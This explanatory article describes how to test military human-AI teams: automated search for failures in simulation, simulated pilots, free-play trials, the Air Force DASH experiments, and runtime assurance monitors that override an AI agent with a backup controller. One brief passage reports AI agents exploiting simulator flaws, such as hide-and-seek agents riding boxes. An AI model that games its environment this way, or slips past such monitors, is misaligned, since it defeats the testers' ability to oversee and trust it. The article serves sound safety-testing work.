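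The case study uses AFSIM, a US Air Force simulation tool. In one scenario, attacking aircraft fly through air defences to a target, and the only input is where they turn. Their chance of survival has three peaks, where the route passes between the defences. A popular search algorithm found only one of them. LANTERN's algorithm, PIONEER, divides the range of inputs into sections and discourages returns to peaks it has already found. Over eight repeated searches, it found 88% of the peaks using about 3% as many simulations as the reference survey, which ran 300,000 at random.

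The other scenario is a fight between two groups of four aircraft. The input is how close one side gets before firing its medium-range missiles, and the output is the average distance by which the missiles miss. A second algorithm, VarBO, concentrates on conditions where the results vary unusually widely. It found 140% more rare extremes than random sampling with the same budget. But in the run the article illustrates, it missed one of the two regions where such extremes occur.

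These are large reductions, but each scenario varied only one input. A campaign for the invented flight might vary a dozen, and RAPT's tests on mathematical functions showed how sharply adding even one input can increase the computation a search needs. The article leaves searches with many inputs to future work. Until someone tries them, the evidence supports using LANTERN to explore ideas for new weapons more than using it to test a finished one.

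### Harm that nobody thought to score

RAPT, adaptive stress testing and LANTERN all need a way to score runs before the search starts. A search that scores only whether the pincer succeeds will not flag the near miss on the way home, even if it happens in a third of the runs. Automated search is therefore better at finding unforeseen conditions that lead to a known kind of harm than at finding unforeseen kinds of harm.

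A broad score reduces the problem considerably. Lee and colleagues scored only how close the aircraft came, yet their search found a fault in three-way coordination, because a score for harm lets the software find any route to that harm. For the invented flight, testers could cover many mistakes that nobody has imagined by scoring the closest distance between any two aircraft and the longest time that ground goes unsearched without the pilot knowing.

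Mullins and colleagues warn that adding scores makes it more likely that every boundary will be found, but also spreads the search more thinly. They suggest searching on a few scores while recording many more, then using the recorded data to work out what caused each boundary. Using software to group the recorded runs by similarity can also reveal behaviour that the engineer did not expect. Even then, an observer who sees only the vehicle's movements may be unable to tell whether two outcomes reflect different decisions or the same decision in different circumstances. Testers can also use novelty search, which rewards runs simply for being unlike earlier ones.

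### Failures that exist only in the simulator

A search for extreme results will also find the simulator's mistakes. If a modelling error lets an aircraft turn impossibly fast into another, the software records the collision just as it would a realistic one. OpenAI's hide-and-seek agents exploited their simulator by riding on boxes, and DARPA's dogfighting agents learned in a simulation with no rules against overloading the airframe.

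Even a small error in the model can produce most of the collisions a search finds. Suppose, with invented figures, that 2% of scenarios end in a false collision because of the error, and 0.1% end in a collision that could really happen. A random sample of 1,000 runs would contain about 20 false collisions, one genuine collision and 979 ordinary flights. A search that collects collisions leaves out the ordinary flights. If it favours neither kind of collision and passes 300 to the detailed simulation, only about 14 will be genuine.

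Testers can remove some false failures in advance by restricting the inputs to what is physically possible. Adaptive stress testing also rewards the agent for choosing likely disturbances, which steers it away from far-fetched sequences but cannot correct a bad model of how the aircraft flies. False failures still have some value, because engineers who trace one to its cause can fix the simulator for later runs.

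The main safeguard is to repeat each failure in a more detailed simulation, as in the staged campaign that Porter and colleagues propose. If the failure recurs, it probably did not come from the simpler model's simplifications, though two simulators that share code may also share an error. If it disappears, it may have moved to a nearby scenario. The sudden drop at 44 seconds in the worked example might move to 47 seconds in the detailed simulation because the aircraft takes slightly longer to turn. A tester who repeated only the 45-second case would see a safe flight and wrongly attribute the original failure to the simpler model. It is safer to run several neighbouring scenarios as well, and to find out why a failure has disappeared before discarding it.

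More detailed physics does not make up for a simplified pilot. If both simulations replace the pilot with a fixed rule, neither can produce the mistake at the ridge.

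## Searching for unfamiliar behaviour with simulated operators

When testers cannot say what a failure would look like, they cannot score flights for harm. They can instead have software search for flights unlike any it has already produced, then judge those flights themselves. For the search to cover the pilot's actions too, the simulation needs a pilot whose behaviour can vary.

### Rewarding difference

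Novelty search, which Joel Lehman and Kenneth Stanley developed, drops the score for harm altogether. Testers choose a few measurements that describe a run, and the software keeps an archive of the measurements from earlier runs. Mattson and Brown (2023), in *Leveraging Human Feedback to Evolve and Discover Novel Emergent Behaviors*, define the novelty of a new run as its average distance from the k most similar runs in the archive:

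Novelty(b) = [dist(b, A₁) + dist(b, A₂) + … + dist(b, Aₖ)] / k

Here b is the new run's list of measurements, and A₁ to Aₖ are its nearest neighbours. The software breeds new scenarios from the runs with the highest novelty, as a genetic algorithm does.

Suppose testers describe each simulated flight by two counts: how often the pilot moves an aircraft to a new area, and how often an aircraft climbs to relay a signal. The archive holds three flights, with counts of (1, 1), (1, 2) and (2, 1), and k is 2, so a flight's novelty is its average distance from its two nearest neighbours. A flight with counts of (2, 2) is 1 away from each, so its novelty is 1. A flight with counts of (5, 5) is 5 away from each, so its novelty is 5 and the search uses it to generate new flights. If the next round produces another (5, 5), that flight is 0 away from the first and 5 away from the next nearest, so its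 novelty is only 2.5. Because a behaviour's novelty falls as copies of it accumulate, the search shifts towards other behaviours.

The choice of measurements still limits what the search can find. If an uncrewed aircraft nearly hits the pilot on a flight whose recorded counts are ordinary, the flight gets a low novelty score. Recording everything does not solve this, because flights can differ in endless ways that are of no interest. Mouret and Clune (2015), in *Illuminating search spaces by mapping elites*, note that novelty search works poorly with very large sets of features, and *Exploring Promising Stepping Stones by Combining Novelty Search with Interactive Evolution* (2012) warns that it gets lost in unrestricted domains.

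### Keeping the worst case of each kind

Quality-diversity search combines novelty with a score. Mouret and Clune's version, MAP-Elites, was originally a way to find good designs, such as the fastest robot for every combination of height and weight. Testers can use it to find bad outcomes instead:

1. They choose a score for how badly a run went and a few features that describe it. They divide each feature into intervals, which gives a grid of cells.
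2. The software runs a batch of random scenarios and puts each one in the cell that matches its features. If several belong in the same cell, it keeps only the worst.
3. It picks a filled cell at random, copies the scenario there, makes small random changes and runs the result.
4. If the new run belongs in an empty cell, the software keeps it. If the cell is occupied, it keeps whichever run went worse.
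5. It repeats steps 3 and 4 until the budget runs out.

For the invented flight, the score could be the longest time, in seconds, that ground goes unsearched without the pilot knowing. The features could be the pilot's reaction time and the distance between the two uncrewed aircraft when one loses its link. Suppose the simulated pilot sometimes assumes that a climbing aircraft has found something, and the display labels a relay climb correctly after about five seconds. A finished grid might then look like this (all numbers are invented).

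| Pilot's reaction time | Under 5 km apart | 5–15 km apart | Over 15 km apart |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under 5 s | 40 | 90 | 140 |
| 5–20 s | 10 | 30 | 45 |
| Over 20 s | 20 | 25 | empty |

The software found the worst case by copying the run that scored 45 and cutting the pilot's reaction time from 6 seconds to 4. The new run scored 140 and replaced the previous worst run in the top right cell, which had scored 60. The grid suggests that quick pilots do worse, which testers might not expect. Quick pilots act on the climb before the label appears, and the aircraft they send to help then has a long way to fly.

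A search for the single worst flight would have returned only the 140, without the pattern around it. But each cell shows an extreme result, so testers cannot use the grid to estimate how often a quick pilot makes the mistake. The empty cell is also ambiguous because, as Mouret and Clune point out, a combination may be impossible or the search may have failed to produce it.

### Joysticks and robot arms

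The best evidence that this method works with people in the loop comes from robotics. In *A Quality Diversity Approach to Automatically Generating Human-Robot Interaction Scenarios*, Fontaine and Nikolaidis (2020) tested software that shares control of a robot arm with its user. The user steers the arm towards a bottle with a joystick, while the software estimates which bottle the user wants and helps move the arm towards it.

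The search varied the bottles' positions and the simulated user's path. The user steered through five points on a straight line to the bottle, and the search could shift each point sideways by up to 5 cm. The score was the time taken to reach the right bottle, with a limit of 10 seconds. One axis of the grid was the distance between bottles, and the other was either the user's total deviation from the straight line or an estimate of how rational the user's steering looked.

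After 10,000 runs, MAP-Elites had filled 57% to 63% of the cells in three versions of the task, compared with 22% to 48% for random search. Random search does badly partly because five random shifts rarely cancel out or all come out small. If each shift is equally likely to fall anywhere in its range, the user's total deviation (the square root of the sum of the squared shifts) is below 1 cm in only about one scenario in 19,000, so 10,000 random runs would probably include no user that accurate.

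The most surprising failure involved an almost perfect user. When one bottle stood close behind the other and the user wanted the far one, the arm got stuck at the near one. Fontaine and Nikolaidis traced this to two causes. The software sharply lowered its estimate of the remaining cost near any bottle, so it overestimated the probability that the user wanted the nearer one. The simulated user also pushed more gently as the arm approached the next point on the path, so the robot's push could cancel the user's. Removing the drop in cost fixed the problem, as did having the user push as hard as possible. A real user would therefore have got the arm moving again, but only by fighting the robot.

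They also tested a simpler method that blends the user's command with the robot's. With this method, the robot hit an obstacle when the user steered it round one side and its own command was to go round the other. This is a clear example of emergent behaviour, because each path was safe alone but their average led into the obstacle.

### Longer tasks and a surrogate

Those runs lasted seconds, but *Surrogate Assisted Generation of Human-Robot Interaction Scenarios* (Bhatt, Nemlekar and colleagues, 2023) added a task that takes a minute or more. A person sticks labels on three boxes while a robot arm stamps them. The two cannot work on the same box at once, so the robot has to predict which box the person will go to next.

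A neural network serves as a surrogate model to save simulator time. A quality-diversity search first runs on the surrogate's predictions. The simulator then runs a selection of the scenarios the search found, and the results go into the final grid and the surrogate's training data. Only 2–4% of the surrogate's predictions landed in exactly the right cell, but most were close enough to spread the real runs across the grid.

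The two studies compared searches by adding up the scores in all filled cells. The table gives the totals after 10,000 simulator runs. For Bhatt and colleagues, it shows the better of the two surrogate methods. Totals are comparable only within a row.

| Task and features of the grid | Random search | Quality-diversity search | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fontaine and Nikolaidis: two bottles, spacing and rationality | 3,464 | 10,128 | 2.9 |
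| Fontaine and Nikolaidis: two bottles, spacing and deviation | 7,782 | 11,216 | 1.4 |
| Fontaine and Nikolaidis: three bottles, spacing and deviation | 7,586 | 11,204 | 1.5 |
| Bhatt and colleagues: joystick, spacing and deviation | 9,647 | 21,400 | 2.2 |
| Bhatt and colleagues: boxes, spacing and wrong predictions | 62,377 | 112,962 | 1.8 |
| Bhatt and colleagues: boxes, robot's path and waiting time | 13,856 | 19,262 | 1.4 |

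The total rises both when a search fills more cells and when it finds slower runs for cells it has already filled, so a ratio of 2 does not mean twice as many failures. In the last row, the surrogate method was not significantly better than plain MAP-Elites.

In one failure, the robot set off for the box that the person was about to label, because it had correctly calculated that the person was more likely to go to one of the other two. It lost a lot of time turning back. In another failure, the robot predicted the person's choice well but moved into an awkward posture and had to stop and replan. The search also exposed bugs in the simulation. For example, the simulated arm could not reach some boxes that the real arm could.

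### Letting people judge what is new

Software that searches for unfamiliar behaviour needs a formula for how different two behaviours are, and the formula may not match what an engineer would find interesting. Research on robot swarms has tackled this problem most directly. Each robot has one sensor, which detects whether another robot is straight ahead. It drives its two wheels at one pair of speeds if so and at another pair if not. These four speeds define the behaviour of the whole swarm, but that behaviour is hard to predict from them.

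In 2018, Daniel Brown and colleagues ran novelty search on such swarms using five measurements that experts had designed, such as average speed and how widely the robots scatter. They found six collective behaviours, including one that nobody had known these robots could produce, in which the swarm mills around a central point.

Mattson and Brown replaced the expert measurements with human judgement. A person sorted pictures of the robots' tracks into kinds, adding a new kind when none fitted, and a neural network learned to place tracks of the same kind close together. For robots with two sensors, a search using the network's distances found 6.1 distinct behaviours on average, compared with 5.1 using the expert measurements and 4.4 in a small random sample. The new method still missed one rare behaviour, in which the robots follow each other round a dented loop.

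Mattson, Clark and Brown (2023), in *Exploring Behavior Discovery Methods for Heterogeneous Swarms of Limited-Capability Robots*, then mixed two types of robot in one swarm. Fully automatic novelty search did little better than random sampling and sometimes did worse. It spent much of its time on aimless movement that scored as new but looked pointless to a person. To address this, they showed someone the three most novel runs from each round of 100, and that person saved any that looked interesting. Over 50 rounds, this produced an average of 16.7 behaviours, compared with 12.0 when the person looked at 150 random runs and 8.7 for the best automatic method. Across all their experiments they found 23 behaviours, 18 of them new for robots this simple. In one, a line of robots chases the others like a snake.

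The researchers judged the runs themselves, so other observers might have saved different ones. The swarms also have no human teammates. But the procedure would suit a military test team, because an experienced pilot could watch the three oddest flights from each overnight search in a few minutes and might recognise a hazard that no formula covers.

Mattson, Raveendra and colleagues (2025), in *Discovery and Deployment of Emergent Robot Swarm Behaviors via Representation Learning*, searched for swarm behaviours in a simulator and tested them on eight real robots. Before searching, they measured how the robots moved and sensed, and adjusted the simulator to match. Behaviours from the adjusted simulator worked on the real robots, while those from an unadjusted one were much less likely to. It is harder to match a simulated operator to a real person in this way.

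### How to simulate an operator

*Integrating Human-AI Teaming into Modeling and Simulation* (Holland, Whitaker and colleagues, 2025) recommends running the actual AI software in military simulations, rather than a model of it, much as Porter and colleagues do. A human pilot cannot be run as software, so a fully simulated team needs a substitute. The table lists four kinds of substitute and how each might behave at the ridge in the invented flight.

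| Kind of model | How it works | At the ridge |
|---|---|---|
| Rules with errors | It follows a written procedure and departs from it with set probabilities | It misreads the climb only if somebody includes that error |
| Policy learned from human data | It imitates what recorded operators did in similar situations | It repeats the mistake if the recordings contain enough examples |
| Cognitive model | It simulates limits on attention and memory, and may learn from experience | It could form the habit itself, after many flights in which climbs preceded finds |
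| Language model | It reads a description of its role and the situation, and writes what the operator says or does | It may misread the climb in a plausible way, or give a textbook answer |

Each way of simulating an operator has a practical drawback. Rules are easy to inspect, but somebody has to think of the errors the simulated operator will make. A learned policy needs recordings of operators, which hardly exist for a new aircraft, and it becomes unreliable in situations those operators never met, which an exploratory search tends to reach. A cognitive model takes specialist work to build for each task. Language models are quick to set up, but their choices are hard to explain.

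Bhatt and colleagues' simulated worker is a common type of rule-based model, called noisily rational. The probability of each action is proportional to e^(−β × cost), where β measures how rational the person is. Suppose a pilot can leave an aircraft where it is, at a cost of 1, or move it, at a cost of 2. The pilot leaves it there 50% of the time when β = 0, 73% when β = 1 and more than 99% when β = 5.

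The formula produces realistic slips, since it makes serious errors rarer than minor ones. But it cannot easily represent the mistake at the ridge, where the pilot reasons well from a false belief. Making the pilot more rational would not help, because a perfectly rational pilot who believed the climb meant a find would also send the other aircraft over.

### DARPA's digital teammates

DARPA has funded research on more realistic simulated operators. *DARPA Issues RFI for Human-Machine Teaming Research Opportunity* (Bennet, 2024) reported in May that the agency was accepting proposals for its Exploratory Models of Human-AI Teams (EMHAT) programme. The programme page, DARPA's *Exploratory Models of Human-AI Teams*, describes a plan to create "digital twins" of varied human teammates using generative AI, expert feedback and AI-assembled knowledge bases. The twins would work with AI systems on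 tasks resembling military ones, to reveal what such teams can and cannot do. Researchers would measure how often teams complete their tasks compared with a baseline, and how the AI adapts to the simulated people. The page gives no results.

*Exploratory Models of Human-AI Teams* (Nguyen, Cohen and colleagues, 2024), which shares its main title with the programme, compared simulated teammates with real ones. It used chat logs from an earlier DARPA programme in which people carried out missions with an AI adviser. Five language models wrote team conversations of 100 turns. Some runs gave the model only the mission and each teammate's role, while others added the chat from a successful real mission, with or without the mission's outcome.

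All five models were more positive than the real team. GPT-4o-mini came closest when given the real chat, while Llama 3.1 8B sometimes tried to write the entire mission in one reply. The models also drifted towards normal, socially acceptable behaviour, which made difficult or disruptive teammates hard to simulate. Nguyen and colleagues think that commercial developers' safety training makes this worse.

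These were small models by today's standards, and the comparison used a single real mission. Newer models would probably write more convincing chat, but they may not be better at playing a tired pilot who has stopped answering the AI, since developers still train models to be helpful and polite. Nguyen and colleagues also simulated only the talk. Nobody in their simulation had to complete a task or act within a few seconds, though a few seconds accounted for most of the difference in the invented grid. They acknowledge that many digital twins can represent the order of events but not how long they take.

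*Simulating Teams with LLM Agents* (2025), which DARPA partly funded, presents interactive two-dimensional environments for studying teams of people and AI. *LLMs as Policy-Agnostic Teammates* (2025) is a case study of language models as stand-ins for human teammates.

Military testers could usefully compare the decisions of real and simulated pilots flying the same scenarios, looking at what they chose, how quickly, and how widely they differed. Matching the average would not be enough, because an unusual pilot may cause the failure. Simulated pilots would also need to make decisions for the same reasons as real ones. Nguyen and colleagues note that people under heavy workload may accept more of a machine's suggestions without trusting it more. A simulated pilot that accepted suggestions out of trust could match them on busy flights and then mislead testers on quiet ones.

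### Does a simulated operator make only the mistakes built into it?

This is the obvious objection to the approach, and one of Bhatt and colleagues' experiments supports it. When they let the search vary the simulated worker's speed and rationality as well as the positions of the boxes, it found broadly the same kinds of failure as before. They suspect this was because they had kept both settings within realistic limits, so the search could not make the worker absurdly slow or erratic.

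The objection is weaker against failures of the team. In Fontaine and Nikolaidis's test, the robot arm got stuck because of ordinary steering, the position of the bottles and a flaw in the robot's software, not because of any mistake built into the nearly perfect simulated user. A simple simulated operator can expose many faults in how a machine responds to people, but it is a poor guide to the odd habits people develop after months with a machine, such as reading meaning into a climb.

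Supporters of simulated operators mostly present them as a way to choose live tests. Bhatt and colleagues expect their method to help developers before user studies, and point out that a study in which people behaved freely might need a very large number of participants to show such rare failures even once. They recreated four of their scenarios with a real robot arm and a person who copied the simulated worker's movements, and Fontaine and Nikolaidis reproduced some of theirs with a real robot and joystick. These demonstrations show that the robot fails if somebody behaves that way, but they don't show whether anybody would. To test that, Fontaine and Nikolaidis suggest putting objects in the same positions and watching what people do.

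Testers can learn more about each failure by running it again with different kinds of simulated operator. If the aircraft come too close with a rule-based pilot, a learned one and a language model, engineers should probably look at the aircraft first. If only one kind of pilot produces the failure, testers need to find out whether real pilots behave like that. For the 140-second case in the grid, they could do this in an afternoon with a handful of experienced pilots in the crew simulator. They would set the aircraft more than 15 km apart, cut one link, and time how long each pilot takes to react to the climb.

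## Live trials with operators and how they are kept safe

When testers measure how pilots in a crew simulator react to a misleading climb, they decide when the aircraft climbs and how busy the pilot is. In an exploratory session, crew members make more of the decisions, so they do things that testers would not have scripted. A live exploratory session is riskier than a scripted flight because nobody can review every manoeuvre in advance.

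### Free play for crews and opponents

In free play, participants have a goal and a few limits, and they decide how to reach the goal. The Department of Defense's February 2025 guidebook passes on advice from the Pentagon's AI office to set aside resources for free play in which any participant, human or machine, can produce emergent behaviour, and to follow up whatever appears. The office also wants testers to assess training with representative troops rather than engineers, contractors or "golden" crews, whose unusual skill can hide a system's faults.

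For the invented flight, the operators should be ordinary squadron pilots who have flown with the two uncrewed aircraft long enough to form habits. An engineer who wrote the relay software should attend the debrief but not fly, because they already know why the aircraft climbs and will not misread it.

Testers can give the crew more freedom gradually. In an early session, the pilot might decide only when to move an aircraft to a new area, while the enemy radars stay put. In later sessions, the pilot picks the routes and tactics, and an opposing team decides when to switch the radars on, where to move them and which links to jam. The safety limits and the means of stopping the session stay the same throughout.

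A DARPA trial with US Marines, described in Paul Scharre's book *Four Battlegrounds* (2023), shows how an opposing side can find weaknesses in a system when it is free to choose its own tactics. Engineers spent six days training a detection system while Marines walked around in front of it. On the seventh day, they put the robot carrying the system in the middle of a traffic circle and challenged eight Marines to approach from about 300 metres away and touch it undetected. All eight succeeded. Two somersaulted the whole way, two hid under a cardboard box, and one walked up disguised in branches stripped from a fir tree.

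The story comes from a DARPA official's recollection, not a published test report. The fault was in the detector alone, so it is not emergent behaviour as Porter and colleagues define it. The story is still a good argument for giving opponents a goal and letting them choose the method. If the engineers had asked the Marines to approach using normal camouflage and cover, they probably would not have discovered the detector's problem with cardboard boxes.

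Opponents who find a trick that works tend to repeat it. Once the testers have recorded the trick and seen it work a second time, they can ban it for the rest of the session so that the opponents have to look for another.

### Rotating roles and adding stress

Two pilots can take turns directing the uncrewed aircraft and commanding the enemy radars. A pilot who has just been misled by a climb knows how to provoke one when commanding the radars, and is therefore a dangerous opponent. The swap itself is also worth testing, because changing roles sometimes confused the Norwegian drone trainees whom Stensrud and colleagues studied. Because pilots will remember any surprise they have seen, planners should keep at least one crew out of the early sessions so that testers can repeat what they found with people who are unprepared for it.

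In its September 2025 guidebook, the Department of Defense recommends measuring how teams perform under stress, heavy workload and fatigue. It also recommends giving testers an interface for altering sensor readings, injecting software faults and creating emergencies during a run, though it concedes that injected events may not capture real-world complexity.

To simulate a lost link, testers can have the software discard the pilot's messages to one aircraft. They need a separate safety link that the test does not affect. Without it, they could not recover the aircraft when it is most likely to misbehave. A change of orders is easier to introduce. A controller can radio a new priority while the pilot is busy, and the testers then check whether each aircraft's task fits the new priority.

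Fatigue is the hardest of these to introduce safely. Testers can compare a simulator session at the end of a full duty day with one in the morning, so that no tired pilot has to fly a real aircraft. They should also schedule some long, dull sessions to bring out complacency, and some very busy ones. Porter and colleagues note that operational tests often use fairly low-intensity scenarios, so testers may never learn which tasks an overloaded operator drops first.

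It makes sense to introduce these disturbances one at a time before combining them. If a tired pilot loses a link just as new orders arrive, the testers may see unexpected behaviour and not know which of the three caused it.

### What to record about the team

Measures of how people and machines work together are less developed than the established measures of a person's workload or a machine's accuracy. In the February guidebook, the Department of Defense calls the assessment of team interaction "incomplete", especially for testing. It proposes measuring how team members see their situation, how they cooperate, and how they divide resources such as attention. The Pentagon's AI office found no ready-made measure of emergence.

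Until better measures exist, testers can combine several partial ones. The table applies the main ones to the invented flight.

| Measure | What to record | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Trust | How reliable the pilot expects an aircraft to be in each condition, beside how reliable it was | One overall rating can hide large errors in both directions |
| Reliance | Whether the pilot hands over a task when free to keep it | Most tests require the crew to use the system |
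| Workload | The pilot's ratings, and the tasks dropped, with and without the AI | Supervising the machine may replace the work it took over |
| Shared awareness | The pilot's account of who is searching where, beside each aircraft's recorded task | Pilots can be confident in a picture that is wrong |
| Handovers | Who each side believed was in control, and how long effective action took | A pilot may acknowledge an alert without understanding it |
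| Attention | Where the pilot looks, and which alerts go unanswered | People can look at a display without taking it in |

Porter and colleagues want testers to measure trust for each task and condition, because an operator asked "Do you trust the system?" will usually answer that it depends. The aim is calibration, meaning that trust matches what the system can do. Suppose an uncrewed aircraft finds 95% of radars over open ground and 65% among ridges, and the pilot expects 80% in both. If half the flights take place over each kind of ground, the average expectation and the average performance are both 80%, and the pilot looks perfectly calibrated. In fact the pilot checks too often over open ground and too little among the ridges. (The figures are invented.)

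What operators say about trust may also differ from what they do. Porter and colleagues therefore suggest making the system optional in some tests, to find out whether crews would choose to use it when a failure has consequences. When a machine works alone after receiving an order, they would also record how often it starts a task other than the one intended, and whether the operator can tell what it is doing.

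Mission results cannot replace these records. The Department of Defense warns in the February guidebook that a good outcome is limited evidence unless testers know the team made its decisions for valid reasons. A pilot who misreads a relay climb may still find a radar by luck, and testers who scored only the result would count that flight as a success.

### The DASH experiments

Since April 2025 the US Air Force has run a series of trials called the Decision Advantage Sprint for Human-Machine Teaming, or DASH. Battle managers, who direct aircraft and weapons from control stations, work on simulated combat problems with AI tools that software teams have built or adapted within a week or two. The tools only recommend options, so a bad recommendation harms nobody during the trial.

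According to AFCEA, an association for military communications specialists, the participants in the first experiment later faced similar scenarios with the new tools. The human-machine teams made decisions seven times faster on average, and the tools produced three times as many valid solutions as people alone. The machines made about as many errors as the humans. Some of the speed gain may have come from experience, since the participants had already practised on similar scenarios.

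The second experiment, in July 2025, was about choosing a weapon for a given target. The Department of War's *Air Force Experiments With AI, Boosts Battle Management Speed, Accuracy* describes how seven teams of developers watched crews work unaided, built tools to help them, and compared crews with and without the tools. Two vendors' tools each produced more than 6,000 solutions to about 20 problems in an hour. Overall, the tools were about as accurate as humans, but in one case only 70% of the recommendations were valid. The organisers said a single change to the algorithm would have raised this above 90%.

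Breaking Defense's *Air Force AI writes battle plans faster than humans can* (2025) gives a general's account of the same experiment. People produced three options in about 16 minutes, while the AI tools produced ten in about eight seconds, a rate 400 times higher. Some of the AI options would not have worked, but the general gave no count. The errors were subtle, such as failing to choose the right kind of sensor for the weather.

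Subtle errors reduce the AI's speed advantage because somebody has to find them. If an operator needed one minute to check each AI option (an invented figure), producing and checking ten options would take just over ten minutes. The AI would then be about five times as fast as the people, instead of 400 times.

In the third experiment, in September 2025, crews from the United States, Canada and Britain planned whole courses of action, such as moving aircraft from a damaged base. Henley reports in *Human-machine teaming in battle management* that people took about 19 minutes and that 48% of their options were viable. The AI tools took less than a minute, and 97% of the best tool's options were viable.

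The organisers deliberately made the problems hard for people. Breaking Defense's *Air Force says AI tools outperform human planners in ‘battle management’ experiment* (2026) quotes the officer in charge, Colonel John Ohlund, as saying that the organisers took operators outside their "comfort zone". Most participants had trained for air operations, but they had an hour to solve problems that also involved ships, space and electronic warfare, using about 20 pages of unfamiliar briefing material. The company behind the 97% tool had reformatted all that material so that its software could process it. Ohlund said that none of the six companies' tools was ready for operational use.

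Weather also mattered less than it would in combat. The simulation could not fully represent it, so staff used "white carding", which means telling participants that something has happened, such as an airfield closing. A tool that chose the wrong sensor for fog, the kind of mistake seen in July, might therefore have scored well in September.

Operators grew more confident during the third experiment. According to Henley, an initially sceptical lieutenant described some of the AI's plans as "about 80% solutions" and said this had increased her trust. Her response to a useful first draft was reasonable, but it does not show that her trust was well calibrated. The published success rates compare machines with people and do not measure how often operators accepted a bad option, which is the failure that matters most for the team.

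Later experiments have tested larger teams. DefenseScoop's *Air Force, Space Force combine multiple AI tools in latest battle management* describes a wargame that used several tools together, so an error in one could cause errors in another. Edwards (2026), in *DAF Advances AI, C2 Modernization in Latest DASH Experiment*, reports a two-week trial in which a Space Force officer led a crew that included Air Force battle managers. Researchers collected workload data, and the trial's lead said they supported the view that both services face much the same decision problems.

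DASH is only partly exploratory. The developers watched crews and changed their tools in response, but the final comparisons used set problems and scores for speed, quantity and quality. A free-play session might instead let operators ignore a tool, give it a mistaken report or ask it for something its builders never intended.

### A regular joint exercise

Porter and colleagues propose a much larger form of free play. The Pentagon would hold a regular exercise for all the services, open to every AI-enabled or autonomous system that had reached a certain maturity, including those already in service. Testers would let the systems interact without planned test points, record what happened, and check afterwards whether their simulations reproduced the behaviour when given the same encounters.

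One shared event would cost less than a separate one for each programme, and troops could use it to practise with new equipment. Testers could also keep monitoring older systems as new ones were added.

The plan depends on every system recording its own data, because human observers could not track all the encounters. Each system would log what it sensed and did, and a shared channel would carry the logs to developers and analysts. Any exercise or real mission could then supply test data.

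Porter and colleagues admit that diagnosing the exact causes of individual behaviours in such an event would be "nearly impossible", because too many things vary at once. If a battery misclassified an uncrewed aircraft, the cause might be the aircraft's descent, a third system's jamming or an operator's setting. They would therefore use the exercise to spot strange behaviour and more controlled tests to explain it. This approach is sensible, but it makes the exercise poorly suited to finding rare hazards that need one exact combination of conditions, since nobody would be arranging for that combination to occur.

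### How runtime assurance works

A crew can experiment freely with real aircraft only if something prevents unexpected behaviour from causing a crash. One option is runtime assurance, which uses a monitor and a trusted backup. The Department of Defense describes the design in the February guidebook, and it would work as follows on one of the uncrewed aircraft.

1. The AI agent and a simpler, more dependable controller run side by side. The simpler one might only be able to turn away, level off and fly to a holding point.
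2. Many times a second, a decision module checks whether it can rely on the agent. It may ask whether the aircraft is in a state that was rare in training, whether the sensor data or the agent's output fall outside the range seen in training, and whether a tiny change in the data would change the output sharply.
3. It also checks physical limits, such as the distance to other aircraft.
4. If a check fails, the module ignores the agent's command and uses the backup's.
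5. When the danger has passed, the module may return control to the agent.

The monitor has to switch to the backup well before the aircraft reaches the limit. Suppose an uncrewed aircraft must stay at least 500 m from the crewed one, and the two are closing at 200 m per second. If the monitor takes one second to react, the gap shrinks by 200 m. If the backup then takes three seconds to reduce the closing speed steadily to zero, the gap shrinks by another ½ × 200 × 3 = 300 m. The monitor must therefore start to react when the aircraft are still 1,000 m apart.

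At a closing speed of 300 m per second, the aircraft get 750 m closer during the same delays. A monitor that always acted at 1,000 m would let them come within 250 m of each other, so it has to take closing speed into account as well as distance. All these figures are invented. Real limits also depend on height, direction, fuel and weather, and the Department of Defense says in the September guidebook that defining such a boundary and checking it in real time is a significant challenge.

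### Safety pilots, boundaries and gradual build-up

The X-62A, the modified F-16 from the 2023 dogfights, combined several of these protections. The Air Force uses this two-seat aircraft to test experimental flight controls. If it exceeds preset limits, automatic trips disconnect the experimental software and return control to the safety pilot.

The safety pilots never had to switch the AI off in those fights, which suggests the agents flew safely but doesn't show how quickly a pilot would have reacted to a dangerous manoeuvre. Porter and colleagues note that people are notoriously bad at watching for rare events over long periods. They urge officials to be extremely sceptical when a programme proposes human oversight as a remedy for a fault, and to make the programme demonstrate that the oversight works. Testers can check this for a safety pilot by injecting faults without warning in a simulator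 and timing the pilot's response.

The uncrewed aircraft in the invented flight have no seat for a safety pilot. Someone on the ground can take over by radio, but cannot feel the aircraft move and depends on a link that may fail. Each aircraft therefore needs instructions for acting on its own, such as flying to a holding point if it receives no signal for five seconds.

Geographic limits protect people outside the test. The range reserves an area of land and sky, and software turns the aircraft back before it reaches the edge. The radius of a level turn is

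r = v² / (g × tan φ),

where v is the speed, g is the acceleration due to gravity and φ is the bank angle. An aircraft flying at 250 m per second and banking at 60 degrees has a turning radius of about 3.7 km, so it travels that much further towards the boundary after starting its turn. If it waits five seconds for a lost link to recover before turning, it covers another 1.25 km. The software boundary has to lie at least 5 km inside the real one, with more added for wind and error. A boundary can also cause trouble of its own, as it did when Search had to correct an agent that turned the wrong way while trying to stay inside its area.

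Building up gradually limits how many new risks the team takes on at once. According to DARPA, the X-62A team worked up to nose-to-nose passes this way while changing more than 100,000 lines of flight-critical software over 21 test flights. After so many changes, testers cannot assume that a previously safe manoeuvre is still safe. By May 2024 the Air Force was confident enough to fly its civilian head, Secretary Frank Kendall, in the AI-controlled jet. *AI-controlled fighter jet takes Air Force secretary on historic ride* (Copp, 2024) reports that the jet flew at more than 550 miles an hour with Kendall on board as it pursued a piloted one.

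For the invented flight, a build-up could start with a real crewed aircraft and two simulated uncrewed ones, which appear on the pilot's displays but cannot hit anything. Next, the testers could add real uncrewed aircraft and keep them 600 m above the pilot (an invented figure). If one took the shortest way home, the recording would show its track crossing the pilot's, without anyone being in danger. The testers would not see this crossing if they kept the crewed aircraft 20 km back instead. They would reduce the height difference only after they had explained every intervention by the monitor, and would restore it after each significant software change.

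Porter and colleagues suggest continuing the build-up after a system enters service, when the system is too dangerous to test fully and too hard to simulate well. They compare this to the training of junior doctors. The military would first field the system's least risky ability, under supervision. As it did that job, the system would record what it would have done with riskier abilities, and testers would use those records to decide when to allow more. For example, a search aircraft could log when it would have fired a missile, long before it carried one. But a logged decision has no effect on anyone, so testers cannot learn from it how the pilot or the enemy would have reacted.

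### Bolder tests and new kinds of failure

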